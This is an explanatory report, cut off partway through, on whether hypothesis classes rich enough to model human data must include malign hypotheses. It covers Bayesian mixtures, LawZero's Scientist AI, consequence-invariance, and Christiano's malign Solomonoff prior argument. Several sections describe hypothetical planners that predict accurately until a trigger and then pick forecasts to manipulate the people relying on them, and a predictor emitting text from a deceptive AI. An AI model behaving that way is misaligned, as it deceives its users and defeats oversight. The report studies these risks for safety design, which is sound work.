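# Whether Any Hypothesis Class Rich Enough to Explain Human Data Must Include Malign Agents

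## Predicting by weighing hypotheses, and the dilemma this creates

Bayesian prediction assigns a probability to each of many possible explanations of the data. Explanations that fit new data well gain probability, those that fit badly lose it, and the forecast is an average of all their predictions, weighted by probability. The mathematics is old and uncontroversial. This report is about a problem that may arise when the data come from people. People plan, bargain and lie, so some of the explanations have to account for that behavior. A set of explanations broad enough to do so may also contain some that are themselves planning agents, and that skew their forecasts to bring about some outcome. Whether it must contain them depends on a few definitions, which come next.

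### How a Bayesian predictor works

A *hypothesis* here is a complete rule that assigns probabilities to the data and to future observations. "She drinks tea when it rains" is not a hypothesis, because it assigns no probabilities for dry days. The *hypothesis class* is the set of all hypotheses a learner can consider. A rule outside the class has a weight of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it, since zero times anything is zero.

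Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, sets out the machinery in a few lines. Every hypothesis $\nu$ in the class $\mathcal{M}$ starts with a positive *prior weight* $w_\nu$, and the weights add up to at most one. The probability that $\nu$ gives to the observed data $x$ is its *likelihood*, $\nu(x)$. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis and adding up gives the mixture:

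$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \, \nu(x)$$

The *posterior weight* of a hypothesis is its term divided by that sum, $w_\nu \nu(x)/\xi(x)$. To predict the next observation, the learner averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior weight, rather than choosing one hypothesis.

Bayes' rule does not supply the prior weights. For large hypothesis classes, they are usually based on *description length*, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis in some fixed language. This is a quantitative form of Occam's razor, in which each extra bit halves the prior weight. A 20-bit hypothesis therefore starts with $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

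A small example shows the parts moving. Someone notes what a colleague drinks each morning for six days: tea, coffee, tea, coffee, tea, coffee. The learner's class has three members, with bit counts invented for the purpose:

- **Coin:** tea or coffee with equal probability every day.
- **Alternation:** tea on odd days and coffee on even days, with 90% probability each time.
- **Switch:** the same as Alternation through day six, and the reverse from day seven on.

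| Hypothesis | Bits | Prior weight | Likelihood of the six days | Posterior weight | Probability of tea on day seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 3 | 1/8 | 0.016 | 9.5% | 50% |
| Alternation | 5 | 1/32 | 0.531 | 80.5% | 90% |
| Switch | 8 | 1/256 | 0.531 | 10.1% | 10% |

Averaging the last column with the posterior weights gives a 78% probability of tea. Coin started with four times the weight of Alternation but ended with far less, because it gave the six days a probability 34 times smaller. Alternation and Switch give the same probability to everything the learner has seen, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value of 8 to 1. Their predictions first differ on day seven, and if the colleague has tea that day, the ratio rises to 72 to 1. If Switch reversed on day 601 instead, six hundred days of data would still leave the ratio at its prior value, and Switch would need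 only a few more bits to write the larger number.

### The guarantee, and when it fails

The case for trusting such a predictor rests on a theorem with a short proof. The mixture is a sum of positive terms, so it can never be smaller than the term for the true rule, $\mu$. If $\mu$ is deterministic, it gives probability 1 to whatever actually happens, so the probability that the mixture gives to the whole history can never drop below $w_\mu$, the prior weight of the truth. That probability shrinks every time the mixture gives less than full probability to the next outcome, so the lower bound limits how much it can shrink in total.

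Hutter concludes that the shortfalls add up to at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ over an infinite future, which is $K \ln 2$ if the true rule is $K$ bits long. For a 100-bit rule, the total shortfall is therefore less than 70. A similar bound on expected squared error applies when the true rule is probabilistic.

The proof requires the sum to include a term for the truth. Without that term there is no floor, and the proof fails. A class that contains a correct hypothesis satisfies *realizability*, and one that doesn't is a case of *misspecification*. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) treats misspecification as the normal situation in applied statistics. Under regularity conditions, the posterior then settles on the member of the class closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability the truth gives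 the data and the probability the model gives it. The posterior's uncertainty ranges also contain the right answer less often than they should, and collecting more data generally does not fix this.

*Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* constructs a simple logistic regression model in which the posterior, with probability 1, fails to converge even to the closest available distribution, although that distribution has substantial prior weight. The example is purpose-built, and according to the same paper, the posterior does converge to the closest model under fairly broad conditions. A wrong model that is close enough may also work perfectly well, as most of applied statistics shows. But misspecification removes the guarantee, which is a serious loss for any safety argument that relies on it.

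### Why designers want broad classes

The obvious remedy is to widen the class until it very likely contains the truth. This seems to have little downside, because the bound above depends only on the prior weight of the truth. As long as that weight stays the same, a designer can add any number of other hypotheses without loosening the bound.

Machine learning has moved in the same direction for its own reasons. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends flexible hypothesis spaces that include any solution that could describe the data, combined with a preference for some solutions over others. For instance, instead of fitting a low-order polynomial, one fits a high-order polynomial and penalises the higher-order terms. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that choosing a simpler class generally means making a stronger assumption about the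 world. Such an assumption can be reasonable for someone who knows a good deal about the process behind the data, but probably not for someone modelling everything that people write and do.

The limiting case is the *Solomonoff mixture*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It includes every program that outputs predictions and gives each hypothesis a prior weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the hypothesis's shortest description. Equivalently, if a universal computer runs a program made of random coin flips, the mixture's probability for a string is, up to a constant factor, the chance that the computer's output begins with that string. Because the class is universal, the prediction bounds hold for any computable environment, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the result for current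 work on multi-agent learning. Realizability then requires only that some computable process generates the data, which is about as weak as such an assumption gets.

This approach has two problems. First, description length depends on the language. Changing the language shifts it by at most a constant, but the constant can be large. Hutter counts 100 bits as a reasonable size, which is a factor of $2^{100}$ in prior weight. Second, no machine can compute the mixture. For any predictor that a machine can compute, there is a computable sequence on which it never does better than guessing, by an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1963. We can build the sequence by repeatedly computing which bit the predictor rates likelier to come next and writing down the other one.

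Practical proposals therefore aim at a *near-universal class*, one that can express almost any computable rule, such as all programs within generous limits. The full Solomonoff class matters here mostly because it is the idealized case, and because the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that malign hypotheses would come to steer some predictions made with it.

### Scientist AI

The question matters in practice because Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the research organisation he founded, intend to build such a predictor. Their design, Scientist AI, is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory is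 weighted by prior times likelihood, as described above, and the prior falls exponentially with the theory's length in bits. The proposal sets no limit on that length, on the grounds that the family of theories has to be expressive enough.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, formalize the design, starting with the training text. Most of what people write is recorded as a claim made by a particular source, and whether the claim is true is treated as a separate unknown. If the Flat Earth Society writes in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the dataset records only that the FAQ contains this claim. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, that this step matters because language comes from agents who write with purposes, and a system that learns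 directly from their text also learns how they pursue those purposes.

A neural network, the Predictor, then learns to answer queries with probabilities, using the Bayesian posterior given the fixed dataset as its training target. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that would help explain what the system has observed. Training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world, and at deployment a guardrail withholds answers whose estimated risk of harm is too high. The paper also proves, under assumptions about training, a bound on the probability of producing a dangerous Predictor. LawZero says the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

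The dilemma depends on the class of hypotheses behind the posterior. These hypotheses are causal models. Each is in effect a program that specifies, for every statement about the world, how its truth depends on other statements and on chance. Every such model gets a positive prior weight. A model is correct if conditioning the prior on it yields the true distribution. Requirement 3.11 of the paper is that the class contains at least one correct model, which is the same as assuming realizability.

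In Remark 3.12, Bengio and colleagues support Requirement 3.11 by arguing that the models are written in a very general language. It includes natural language, mathematics, and computer code of unrestricted length, under a prior that exponentially favours short descriptions. They invoke the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person could carry out by following rules, and conclude that the class can express every known scientific model. Because this argument depends on the breadth of the class, a designer who narrowed the language to keep something out would need a new reason to believe Requirement 3.11.

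With such breadth, according to an appendix to the paper, the posterior "may contain latent models of malicious agents without being one." The Predictor is a network that only approximates this posterior, so it can go wrong in ways the posterior does not, but the dilemma concerns the posterior itself.

### The dilemma

Stating the dilemma requires a few more terms. A *planner* is a computation that compares the expected results of possible outputs and picks the one that best serves a goal. A *modelled agent* is an agent that a hypothesis describes as part of the world it predicts, the way a novel describes a character. A *malign hypothesis* fits past data well, but its predictions are at least sometimes chosen for their effect on whoever relies on them. It may have a *trigger*, a condition absent from the training data under which its predictions are chosen for that effect instead of for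 accuracy.

In the tea example, Switch looks like a hypothesis with a trigger because it matches the record perfectly and then departs from it on day seven. It is not malign, because nothing in it chooses the day-seven prediction for the effects that prediction would have.

The argument then has three premises:

1. Human data need a rich class. No narrow class contains a correct account of what people say and do.
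2. A rich class contains planners. A class that can express the processes behind human behaviour can express computations that choose outputs to serve goals.
3. A class with planners contains malign hypotheses. If the class can express a planner, it can also express a hypothesis in which a planner picks the predictions for ends of its own.

If all three premises hold, any class that can explain human data contains malign hypotheses. The designer can keep the class narrow and accept misspecification, which loses the guarantee, or make it rich and include malign hypotheses. An *intermediate class* would avoid this dilemma if it were rich enough to fit human data but restricted so that malign hypotheses are absent or detectable. Anyone who proposes one has to reject a premise, or at least show that "rich" means something weaker in premise 1 than in premise 2.

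The conclusion establishes only *admission*, meaning that the class contains a malign hypothesis, whatever its weight. It does not settle *influence*, which is whether malign hypotheses have enough posterior weight to change a prediction that matters. In a weighted average, a hypothesis with posterior weight $w$ can move a predicted probability by at most $w$. Switch, with a weight of 10%, lowers the forecast of tea from 86% to 78%. With a weight of one in a billion, its effect would be too small to notice.

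Much of Bengio and colleagues' 2025 response to the worry about hidden goals concerned how much weight theories with such goals would get. They calculated that ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" cut a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024. This is a reason to expect such theories to have little influence, but it doesn't affect whether the hypothesis class includes them.

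## The difference between describing an agent and acting as one

The third premise of the dilemma is that a hypothesis class containing planners also contains malign hypotheses. Whether this follows depends on what "malign" means. By the working definition, a hypothesis is malign if its predictions are sometimes chosen for their effect on whoever relies on them, but this is too loose for the hard cases.

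### What makes a hypothesis malign

A hypothesis is malign if it meets three conditions:

1. It fits the past data about as well as the honest hypotheses in the class.
2. In at least one possible situation, a planner picks the prediction by comparing what would happen if people relied on each of the predictions it could give.
3. The predicted event does not depend on that planner's choice, except through people's reliance on the prediction.

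Condition 1 is included because a hypothesis that fits the data badly soon loses its weight. Condition 2 rules out ordinary mistakes, and condition 3 rules out accurate models of people. A hypothesis that reproduces a thief's decision to steal on Tuesday describes the world correctly, because the decision causes the theft. A planner's choice to forecast "no rain" doesn't affect the weather, so the forecast can be wrong.

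The goal can be anything. A planner that exaggerates flood forecasts so that people leave early meets all three conditions, even if its motive is kind. A planner that only wants a good accuracy record can also meet them if it picks forecasts that come true because people rely on them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer with the same motive, who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, and throws the game. He does not meet condition 3, because his own play causes the loss whether or not anyone relies on his forecast.

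A hypothesis that is merely wrong can do as much damage as a malign one, and its errors may happen to benefit someone. Suppose a model of house prices misses a downturn, which benefits people who are selling. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Likewise, the house-price model would make the same error if it hurt sellers, whereas a planner working for the sellers would change its forecast.

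### Four test cases

A hypothesis that predicts a fraudster's emails has to represent planning, because the fraudster picks each phrase for its effect on the victim. Suppose it gives an 80% probability that the next message will mention a frozen account. The planning it represents compares emails by what the victim will do, not by their effect on the predictor's users, so condition 2 fails. Condition 3 also fails, since the email contains whatever the fraudster decides to write. The hypothesis is an accurate model of a malicious person. Users only need to remember that the 80% is about what the fraudster will write, not whether any account is frozen. Scientist AI separates these two questions by recording text as a claim by a source.

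The strategist is a harder case. Suppose a general knows that the enemy consults the predictor before every move. The general resolves to burn the bridges if the enemy crosses the border, because a forecast of burnt bridges will keep the enemy at home. A hypothesis that models the general correctly gives a prediction that a planner selected for its effect on the people relying on it, so condition 2 holds. Condition 3 fails, because the general really would burn the bridges. It would be odd to call this hypothesis malign, since it may be the truth about a world with such a general in it, and a designer who excluded it would lose realizability.

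Accurate forecasts of this sort can still be dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a user who asks a predictor what a full solution to the AI alignment problem, published a year from now, would look like. The predictor may predict that the most likely author is a deceptive AI that wrote the text to manipulate whoever asked. It then outputs the manipulative text because its forecast is right, or nearly right. Removing malign hypotheses from the class does not prevent this, so a safeguard has to apply to the questions people ask or the answers the system releases.

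The bank run brings in a forecast that changes what it forecasts. Suppose depositors stay calm if the published probability of a run is below 50%, in which case the true chance is 5%, and panic otherwise, in which case it is 95%. Two forecasts are then accurate once published, 5% and 95%. Bengio and colleagues write the requirement as

$$q = Q(\text{run} \mid \text{do}(\text{publish } q))$$

where "do" means that someone sets the published number from outside, and $Q$ is the predictor's estimate of what follows. Sometimes no number satisfies it. If a high forecast prompts the central bank to step in, so that forecasts below 50% lead to a 90% chance of a run and all others to a 10% chance, every possible forecast is wrong by at least 40 points.

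A hypothesis that correctly predicts what would follow from each published number is not malign, although its answers depend on how readers react. LawZero's minimal sense of "caring" about consequences is too broad here, because it would include this hypothesis merely because consequences influence its output in some way. But accuracy does not determine which of the two numbers to publish. If a planner inside the hypothesis picks 95% because a run would serve the planner's ends, the hypothesis is malign even though its forecast is perfectly accurate.

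Scientist AI avoids leaving that choice to the Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking it only what would happen if it output $q$, for various values of $q$, and they note that answering such counterfactual questions accurately is still an open problem. In Bengio and colleagues' version, the code around the Predictor makes the final choice. The code still chooses a prediction for its effects, but it uses explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

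The last case is a program that simulates a mind and reports the mind's outputs as its predictions of, for example, tomorrow's rainfall. The rain does not depend on what the mind outputs, so condition 3 holds. Whether the hypothesis is malign depends on how the mind chooses its outputs. If the mind is a meteorologist who honestly forecasts from the charts, the hypothesis is a roundabout weather model. If the mind has worked out that people rely on its outputs, and picks them for what those people will then do, the hypothesis is malign. The two minds can make the same predictions for every day in the record, because a mind with plans for later has good reason to be accurate until then. Christiano's argument about the Solomonoff mixture concerns minds of the second kind.

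### Containing agents without being one

Bengio and colleagues claim that a posterior can model malicious agents without being one, mainly because conditioning on data gives it no goal for its outputs to serve. The update does not depend on the consequences of those outputs. Published predictions enter it only as interventions, whose effects the posterior can estimate but is not optimized to bring about.

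They add that if an explanation involving a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, people could find it by asking the system to explain the data. Such an explanation would also make the system more cautious, because a hypothesis that really models a malicious agent assigns high probability to the harm the agent does, which pushes the guardrail towards withholding answers. They treat the remaining worry, a malicious process hidden in the neural network, as a departure from the posterior to be handled separately.

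This is convincing for the fraudster and the general. They are part of the world the hypothesis describes, and a good description of them includes the damage they do.

The argument is much less convincing for the scheming mind. Although an average has no goals, one of its terms can have them, and a term with enough weight moves the result. Such a hypothesis need not give harm a high probability, because the planner picks that probability too, and a low one would usually suit it better. Asking the system for explanations might still expose the planner, if it shows up in what the system states. So the argument shows that describing agents doesn't make the posterior an agent, but it doesn't settle whether some of the hypotheses inside the posterior are malign.

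### Consequence-invariance

Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained in the standard way, to give high probability to the observed labels, is not goal-directed in this sense, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class is. Bengio and colleagues formalize the idea as a property called *consequence-invariance*.

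The definition uses shuffles of the future. A shuffle $\sigma$ is a reversible rule that sends each possible world to one with the same past, and it must leave the prior probability of every event unchanged. If someone will toss a fair coin next year, swapping heads and tails in every world is a shuffle. A predictor is consequence-invariant if shuffling a question never changes the answer:

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) \quad \text{for every shuffle } \sigma$$

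A predictor that gives heads 60% and tails 40% fails, since the shuffle turns the question about heads into the question about tails.

The exact Bayesian posterior always passes. The data $D$ lie in the past, so the shuffle leaves them alone, and it does not change prior probabilities either. Therefore

$$P(\sigma y \mid \sigma x, D) = \frac{P_0(\sigma y \wedge \sigma x \wedge D)}{P_0(\sigma x \wedge D)} = \frac{P_0(y \wedge x \wedge D)}{P_0(x \wedge D)} = P(y \mid x, D)$$

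where $P_0$ is the prior. Passing doesn't require being any good at prediction, since a predictor that answers 50% to everything passes too.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the property with a random walk. A counter moves one step left or right at each tick. The chance that it moves right equals the probability the predictor has published for that step, except that anything below 25% counts as 25% and anything above 75% counts as 75%. Publishing any forecast within that range therefore makes it accurate, so a predictor could steer the counter without ever being wrong. To bring it to +10 and hold it there, the predictor would publish 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

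The shuffle that catches this is a mirror. It swaps left and right by flipping the random bits that decide each step and replacing every published number $q$ with $1-q$. Let $b(z)$ be the amount by which the forecast of a right step at position $z$ exceeds one half. Invariance under the mirror then means

$$b(-z) = -b(z)$$

so any push to the right at 5 needs an equal push to the left at −5. The rule for reaching +10 pushes right at both, and it also pushes right at 0, where $b$ has to be zero. No consequence-invariant predictor can follow it.

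The protection does not cover a target that the mirror leaves in place. A rule that pushes the counter back to 0 from both sides has $b(-5) = 1/4$ and $b(5) = -1/4$, which passes. A rule that pushes the counter further from 0 on whichever side it is already on also passes. More shuffles give more protection. In a variant of the example, the positions form a circle and the starting point is random, so rotations of the circle are also shuffles. No position is then special, and an invariant predictor cannot steer toward any particular one.

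The other limit is that the property is relative to the prior. The mirror counts as a shuffle only because the example gives a uniform prior to the numbers the predictor might publish. If the prior instead put all its probability on one set of self-confirming forecasts, the posterior would be that same set and would satisfy the property. Bengio and colleagues accept that any definition the posterior always satisfies has this limit.

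For the dilemma, I think this second limit matters most.

The proof above works for any prior, including one that gives weight to malign hypotheses. Such a prior already distinguishes the futures a planner favours from the rest, so fewer shuffles preserve it and the requirement becomes weaker. The training version of consequence-invariance serves as a premise of the paper's safety bound because consequence-invariance can rule out goals that training adds to the posterior, though it cannot rule out goals already in the hypothesis class.

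### Is agency in the program or in the description?

Condition 2 requires a planner, which raises the old and unsettled question of whether being an agent is a fact about a system or a matter of how somebody describes it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, still treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work to be done.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat it as a choice between descriptions. One can describe a system as a device, by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, by a goal and the assumption that the system mostly takes the best action for that goal. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

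$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities that the mixture of all agent descriptions and the mixture of all device descriptions give to the behaviour.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions have a balloon as the goal. The device descriptions set each move by the previous move and whatever is directly ahead. The likelihoods they report imply these odds:

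| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another; agents may not switch goals | Device | 1 trillion to 1 |
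| The same path; agents may switch goals | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |

The last two rows are for the same path by the triangle, but allowing for agents that change their minds reversed an overwhelming verdict. Orseau and colleagues conclude that an observer can describe any physical system either way, and that what matters is how much sense each description makes to that observer.

Kenton and colleagues object that this approach is based only on a system's actual behaviour, so it can wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse learns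 of this, the mouse changes its choice.

Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

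This definition fits hypotheses poorly. All the predictions a malign planning program would make over the next century could be written out as one enormous table. The table adapts to nothing, so it is not an agent under this definition, and it has no designer or training process to consider either. It is in the class simply because the language can express it. Relying on the table would do the same harm as relying on the program, but the table is unimportant because it needs vastly more bits, so a simplicity prior gives it almost no weight.

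Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take this much further. They consider four properties that a system needs to be an agent: a boundary, being the source of its own actions, a goal, and adaptation to its inputs. They argue that each depends on a prior choice by the observer. For instance, a system always has too many possible goals. A broken thermostat stuck at 20° can have the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

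The most important choice here is where to draw the boundary. The fraudster inside a hypothesis is an agent, but the hypothesis as a whole is a predictor of emails.

Others think the answer lies inside the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour can mislead and that one has to look at the mechanisms producing it. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, look for separate beliefs and preferences that jointly select actions. An agent is supposed to fit its beliefs to the world and act to make the world fit its preferences. This approach suits hypotheses quite well, because a hypothesis is a program that someone could in principle read. Whether the code ranks outcomes and searches for the output that leads to the best one seems about as factual a question as any in this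 area.

But reading the code would settle only condition 2. Condition 3 concerns how the hypothesis relates to the world, so we can't establish it by inspecting the program alone. For example, a causal model in which a planner's choice determines whether it rains has the same form as an accurate model of the general and the bridges. But the general exists and controls the bridges, while nobody controls the rain.

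### What this means for a rule against agents

Banning agents from the hypothesis class would be the simplest way to keep out malign hypotheses, but whether that works depends on what the ban covers.

A ban based on behaviour cannot reliably exclude malign hypotheses before their triggers. Until then, a malign hypothesis can make the same predictions as an honest one, so any score computed from those predictions is the same for both.

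Banning a format does not exclude agents from a near-universal class either. Suppose the designer deletes every hypothesis written as a goal plus a search for the best action, and keeps all the devices. Orseau and colleagues point out that with a Solomonoff prior, the devices already include an interpreter for agents. Any agent can therefore return as a device whose description is longer by at most the interpreter's length in bits, which lowers its weight by at most a fixed factor.

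Definitions of agency built for software engineering can exclude hypotheses that act as agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires an agent to have memory and to pursue goals across interactions, so a language model that keeps no state between calls does not qualify. But a hypothesis that receives the whole history as input needs no memory of its own and could plan afresh at every step.

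A ban on all planning, if it could be enforced, would exclude the scheming mind. It would also exclude the fraudster, the general and every other hypothesis that predicts people by working out what they would do to get what they want. The ban would also limit the questions the system could answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) observes that a world model that can identify the best action for some agent is very likely running some sort of optimisation to find it.

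The remaining option is a rule that a hypothesis may use a planner only to predict things the corresponding agent really controls. Such a rule would keep the fraudster and exclude the rain-maker. But before the learner has seen any data, the designer would have to state which agents exist and what each of them controls. That is easy for an email and its author. For an election, or a share price that thousands of traders affect, the designer would have to write much of the theory of the world by hand.

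## The argument that a class of all programs is malign

A designer could also impose no rule on planners and admit every program, as the Solomonoff mixture does. Paul Christiano's 2016 blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* argues that planners would then control many of the predictions people care about. These planners are not models of anyone on Earth. They live in simulated universes, and they have worked out that somebody elsewhere may be relying on a predictor that includes their universe among its hypotheses. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument with examples and estimates. It has five steps:

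1. Short programs can specify whole universes.
2. Agents with goals evolve in some of those universes.
3. Some of these agents work out that such predictors exist, and want to influence them.
4. They gain control of the part of their universe that supplies the program's output.
5. The whole program is shorter than the honest hypothesis that fits the same data.

If all five steps hold, the agents reproduce the data accurately until a prediction matters enough, and then output whatever serves their goals. The first four steps concern whether the class includes such agents, and the fifth concerns whether they influence its predictions. Most of the disagreement is over the fifth.

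### Short programs with long histories

The Solomonoff prior weights a program by its length, regardless of how long it runs. A loop that repeats $10^{1000}$ times can take fewer characters to write than one that repeats 7,394,811,206 times. Similarly, a program that simulates a universe from its first moment may be shorter than one that simulates a single town, because the town's starting state is full of detail.

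A very roundabout program can be the shortest one. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which every character must appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to start with a command that means "run the following as ordinary Python", writing each of its characters ten times, and then put the ordinary program in quotation marks. Likewise, the shortest program that predicts what a person types next might simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours.

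To estimate how short such a program could be, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Hobbyists have written it in as little as 6 bytes, depending on the language, and Xu counts about 4 of those as real information. A starting pattern on an 8×8 block takes 64 bits, or 8 bytes. A rule for reading the output, such as "report this cell at very long intervals", takes perhaps 2 more bytes. Xu puts the total at about 16 bytes and suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

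The estimate for the starting pattern has the least support of these figures. A ten-cell pattern can grow forever, and a variant of the game has a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself, but these examples are far from enough to show that some 8×8 pattern leads to intelligent life. Xu's case rests on evolution being a simple process that probably occurs in many universes, with no limit on how long it can take.

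However, pointing to a very late moment may take many bits, an observation that Cole Wyeth credits to Abram Demski in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Xu answers that some enormous numbers can be written briefly. This works if the reading only has to start late enough, since the agents can prepare for a round number like $10^{1000}$, but not if the program has to pick out one particular event in a long history.

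### Why simulated agents would bother

Christiano retold the story in a discussion of a critique, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A civilisation spreads through its universe, works out all of its physics, and discovers that a 22-state Turing machine would reproduce it. The beings don't see Turing machines as a natural foundation for reality, but they know that some civilisations use them to define a universal prior. They take the match as a clue and use a tiny fraction of their resources to influence anyone who might be reasoning with such a prior.

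The argument works even if few civilisations do this. If one in a thousand does, the program needs about ten extra bits to specify a universe in which it happens, since $2^{10}$ is about 1,000. An objection that step 3 is unlikely therefore lowers the agents' weight somewhat, but it doesn't defeat the argument unless it shows that the behaviour is impossible or astronomically rare.

The blogger nostalgebraist makes an objection of the stronger kind in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The Solomonoff mixture is uncomputable, while the agents live in computable universes, so they can't simulate a predictor that uses it, even though they could influence its predictions. They could simulate a predictor that uses a practical approximation, but they couldn't influence it, because practical approximations favour fast programs and a program that has to run an entire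 universe before it prints anything is extremely slow. A simulation of a predictor that in turn simulates the agents would also run more slowly than their own lives, so the moment they hoped to control would be in their past by the time they saw it.

One commenter replies that predicting a process can take much less work than running it. An expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess which kinds of advice the government will trust without building a copy of it. nostalgebraist objects that the predictor contains agents who use an approximation of the predictor, which contains agents using a coarser approximation, and so on. Small errors at each level might change the result completely, just as a theory of flight that ignores the thin layer of air around a wing gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. The first commenter answers that chess programs play well even when they treat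 their opponents' deeper reasoning as random moves.

The participants also discussed *reflective oracles*, a mathematical device that lets programs consult predictions about programs like themselves. The oracle's probabilities remain correct after the programs have reacted to them. If a universe always does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the only consistent answer is a coin flip, so one participant suspected that agents could send only noise through the prior. Another replied that if only 2 of $2^{100}$ possible actions are consistent, the oracle has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. Nobody in the exchange had a formal model of the case that matters, so I don't think the exchange settles whether step 3 is possible.

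Conclusions about the ideal mixture may also not apply to anything a machine can run. Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that Solomonoff priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate, but that computable approximations do not always converge.

The remaining doubts are about whether the agents would want to influence predictors. Doing so uses computing power that they could spend on things they value directly. Xu replies that the computing power needed is roughly fixed, while the number of universes they might influence is large. Agents with opposing goals might also cancel each other out, but a single simple universe could outweigh the others, and a hundred equally strong civilisations could each act with a 1% chance. Another possibility, which nostalgebraist raises, is that beings who all reason alike would see that everyone is better off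 if nobody manipulates anyone, and would leave the prior alone. This works only if there are no naive predictors for them to exploit.

### Reaching the output

A program of this kind has one set of instructions for running its universe and another for deciding what to print. The inhabitants can study the first set by doing physics, but nothing in their universe reveals the second. The critic quantifies their uncertainty using a ten-state Turing machine with 80 situations in which it can print 0, 1 or nothing. This gives $3^{80}$ possible printing rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Each rule also has an equally likely counterpart with 0 and 1 swapped. The critic concludes that the inhabitants have almost no control over what the program prints.

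Christiano replies that the agents don't need to know which rule applies to them. The same universe, with the same inhabitants, occurs in many programs with different reading rules. The agents only need some of the shorter rules to produce the right string, and they can try many at once. For instance, they could write the string in the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter, or in particle collisions more energetic than any that occur naturally.

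The swap is less of a problem than it seems. Suppose the data so far are 0100 and the agents want the predictor to expect a 1 next, so they write 01001. Under a swapped rule the program prints 10110, which contradicts the data at the first digit, so the program loses all its weight before it can predict a 0. Swapped rules halve the prior weight of the agents, but also that of the honest hypothesis, because a program that reads a camera must also output the digits the right way round.

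A similar answer applies to timing. The simplest reading rules start at the beginning of the universe, long before anyone could control what they read. But there were no cameras then either, so the honest hypothesis also needs to specify a starting time. The critic eventually accepted that writing a long string somewhere makes it somewhat more likely to appear in the output, but still expected the agents' control to be very limited, so the remaining disagreement was quantitative.

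### The bit count

Suppose the data come from a camera. The honest program describes our universe and then picks out the camera:

$$L_{\text{honest}} = U + C$$

Here $U$ is the number of bits for the laws and starting conditions of our universe, and $C$ is the number needed to locate the camera and turn its physical states into zeros and ones. The agents' program has a different bill:

$$L_{\text{agents}} = U' + R + W + T$$

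$U'$ is the number of bits needed to specify the agents' universe, and $R$ is the number needed to specify a reading rule that they succeed in controlling. $W$ reflects how rarely such agents take up the project and later turn on the people relying on them. $T$ is the number of bits needed to pick out this camera from all the targets they might care about, roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of targets. The program doesn't have to describe our universe, because the agents find it by searching. The search takes an enormous amount of computation but adds nothing to the program's length.

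If the two universes are equally simple, the agents' program is shorter whenever

$$R + W + T < C$$

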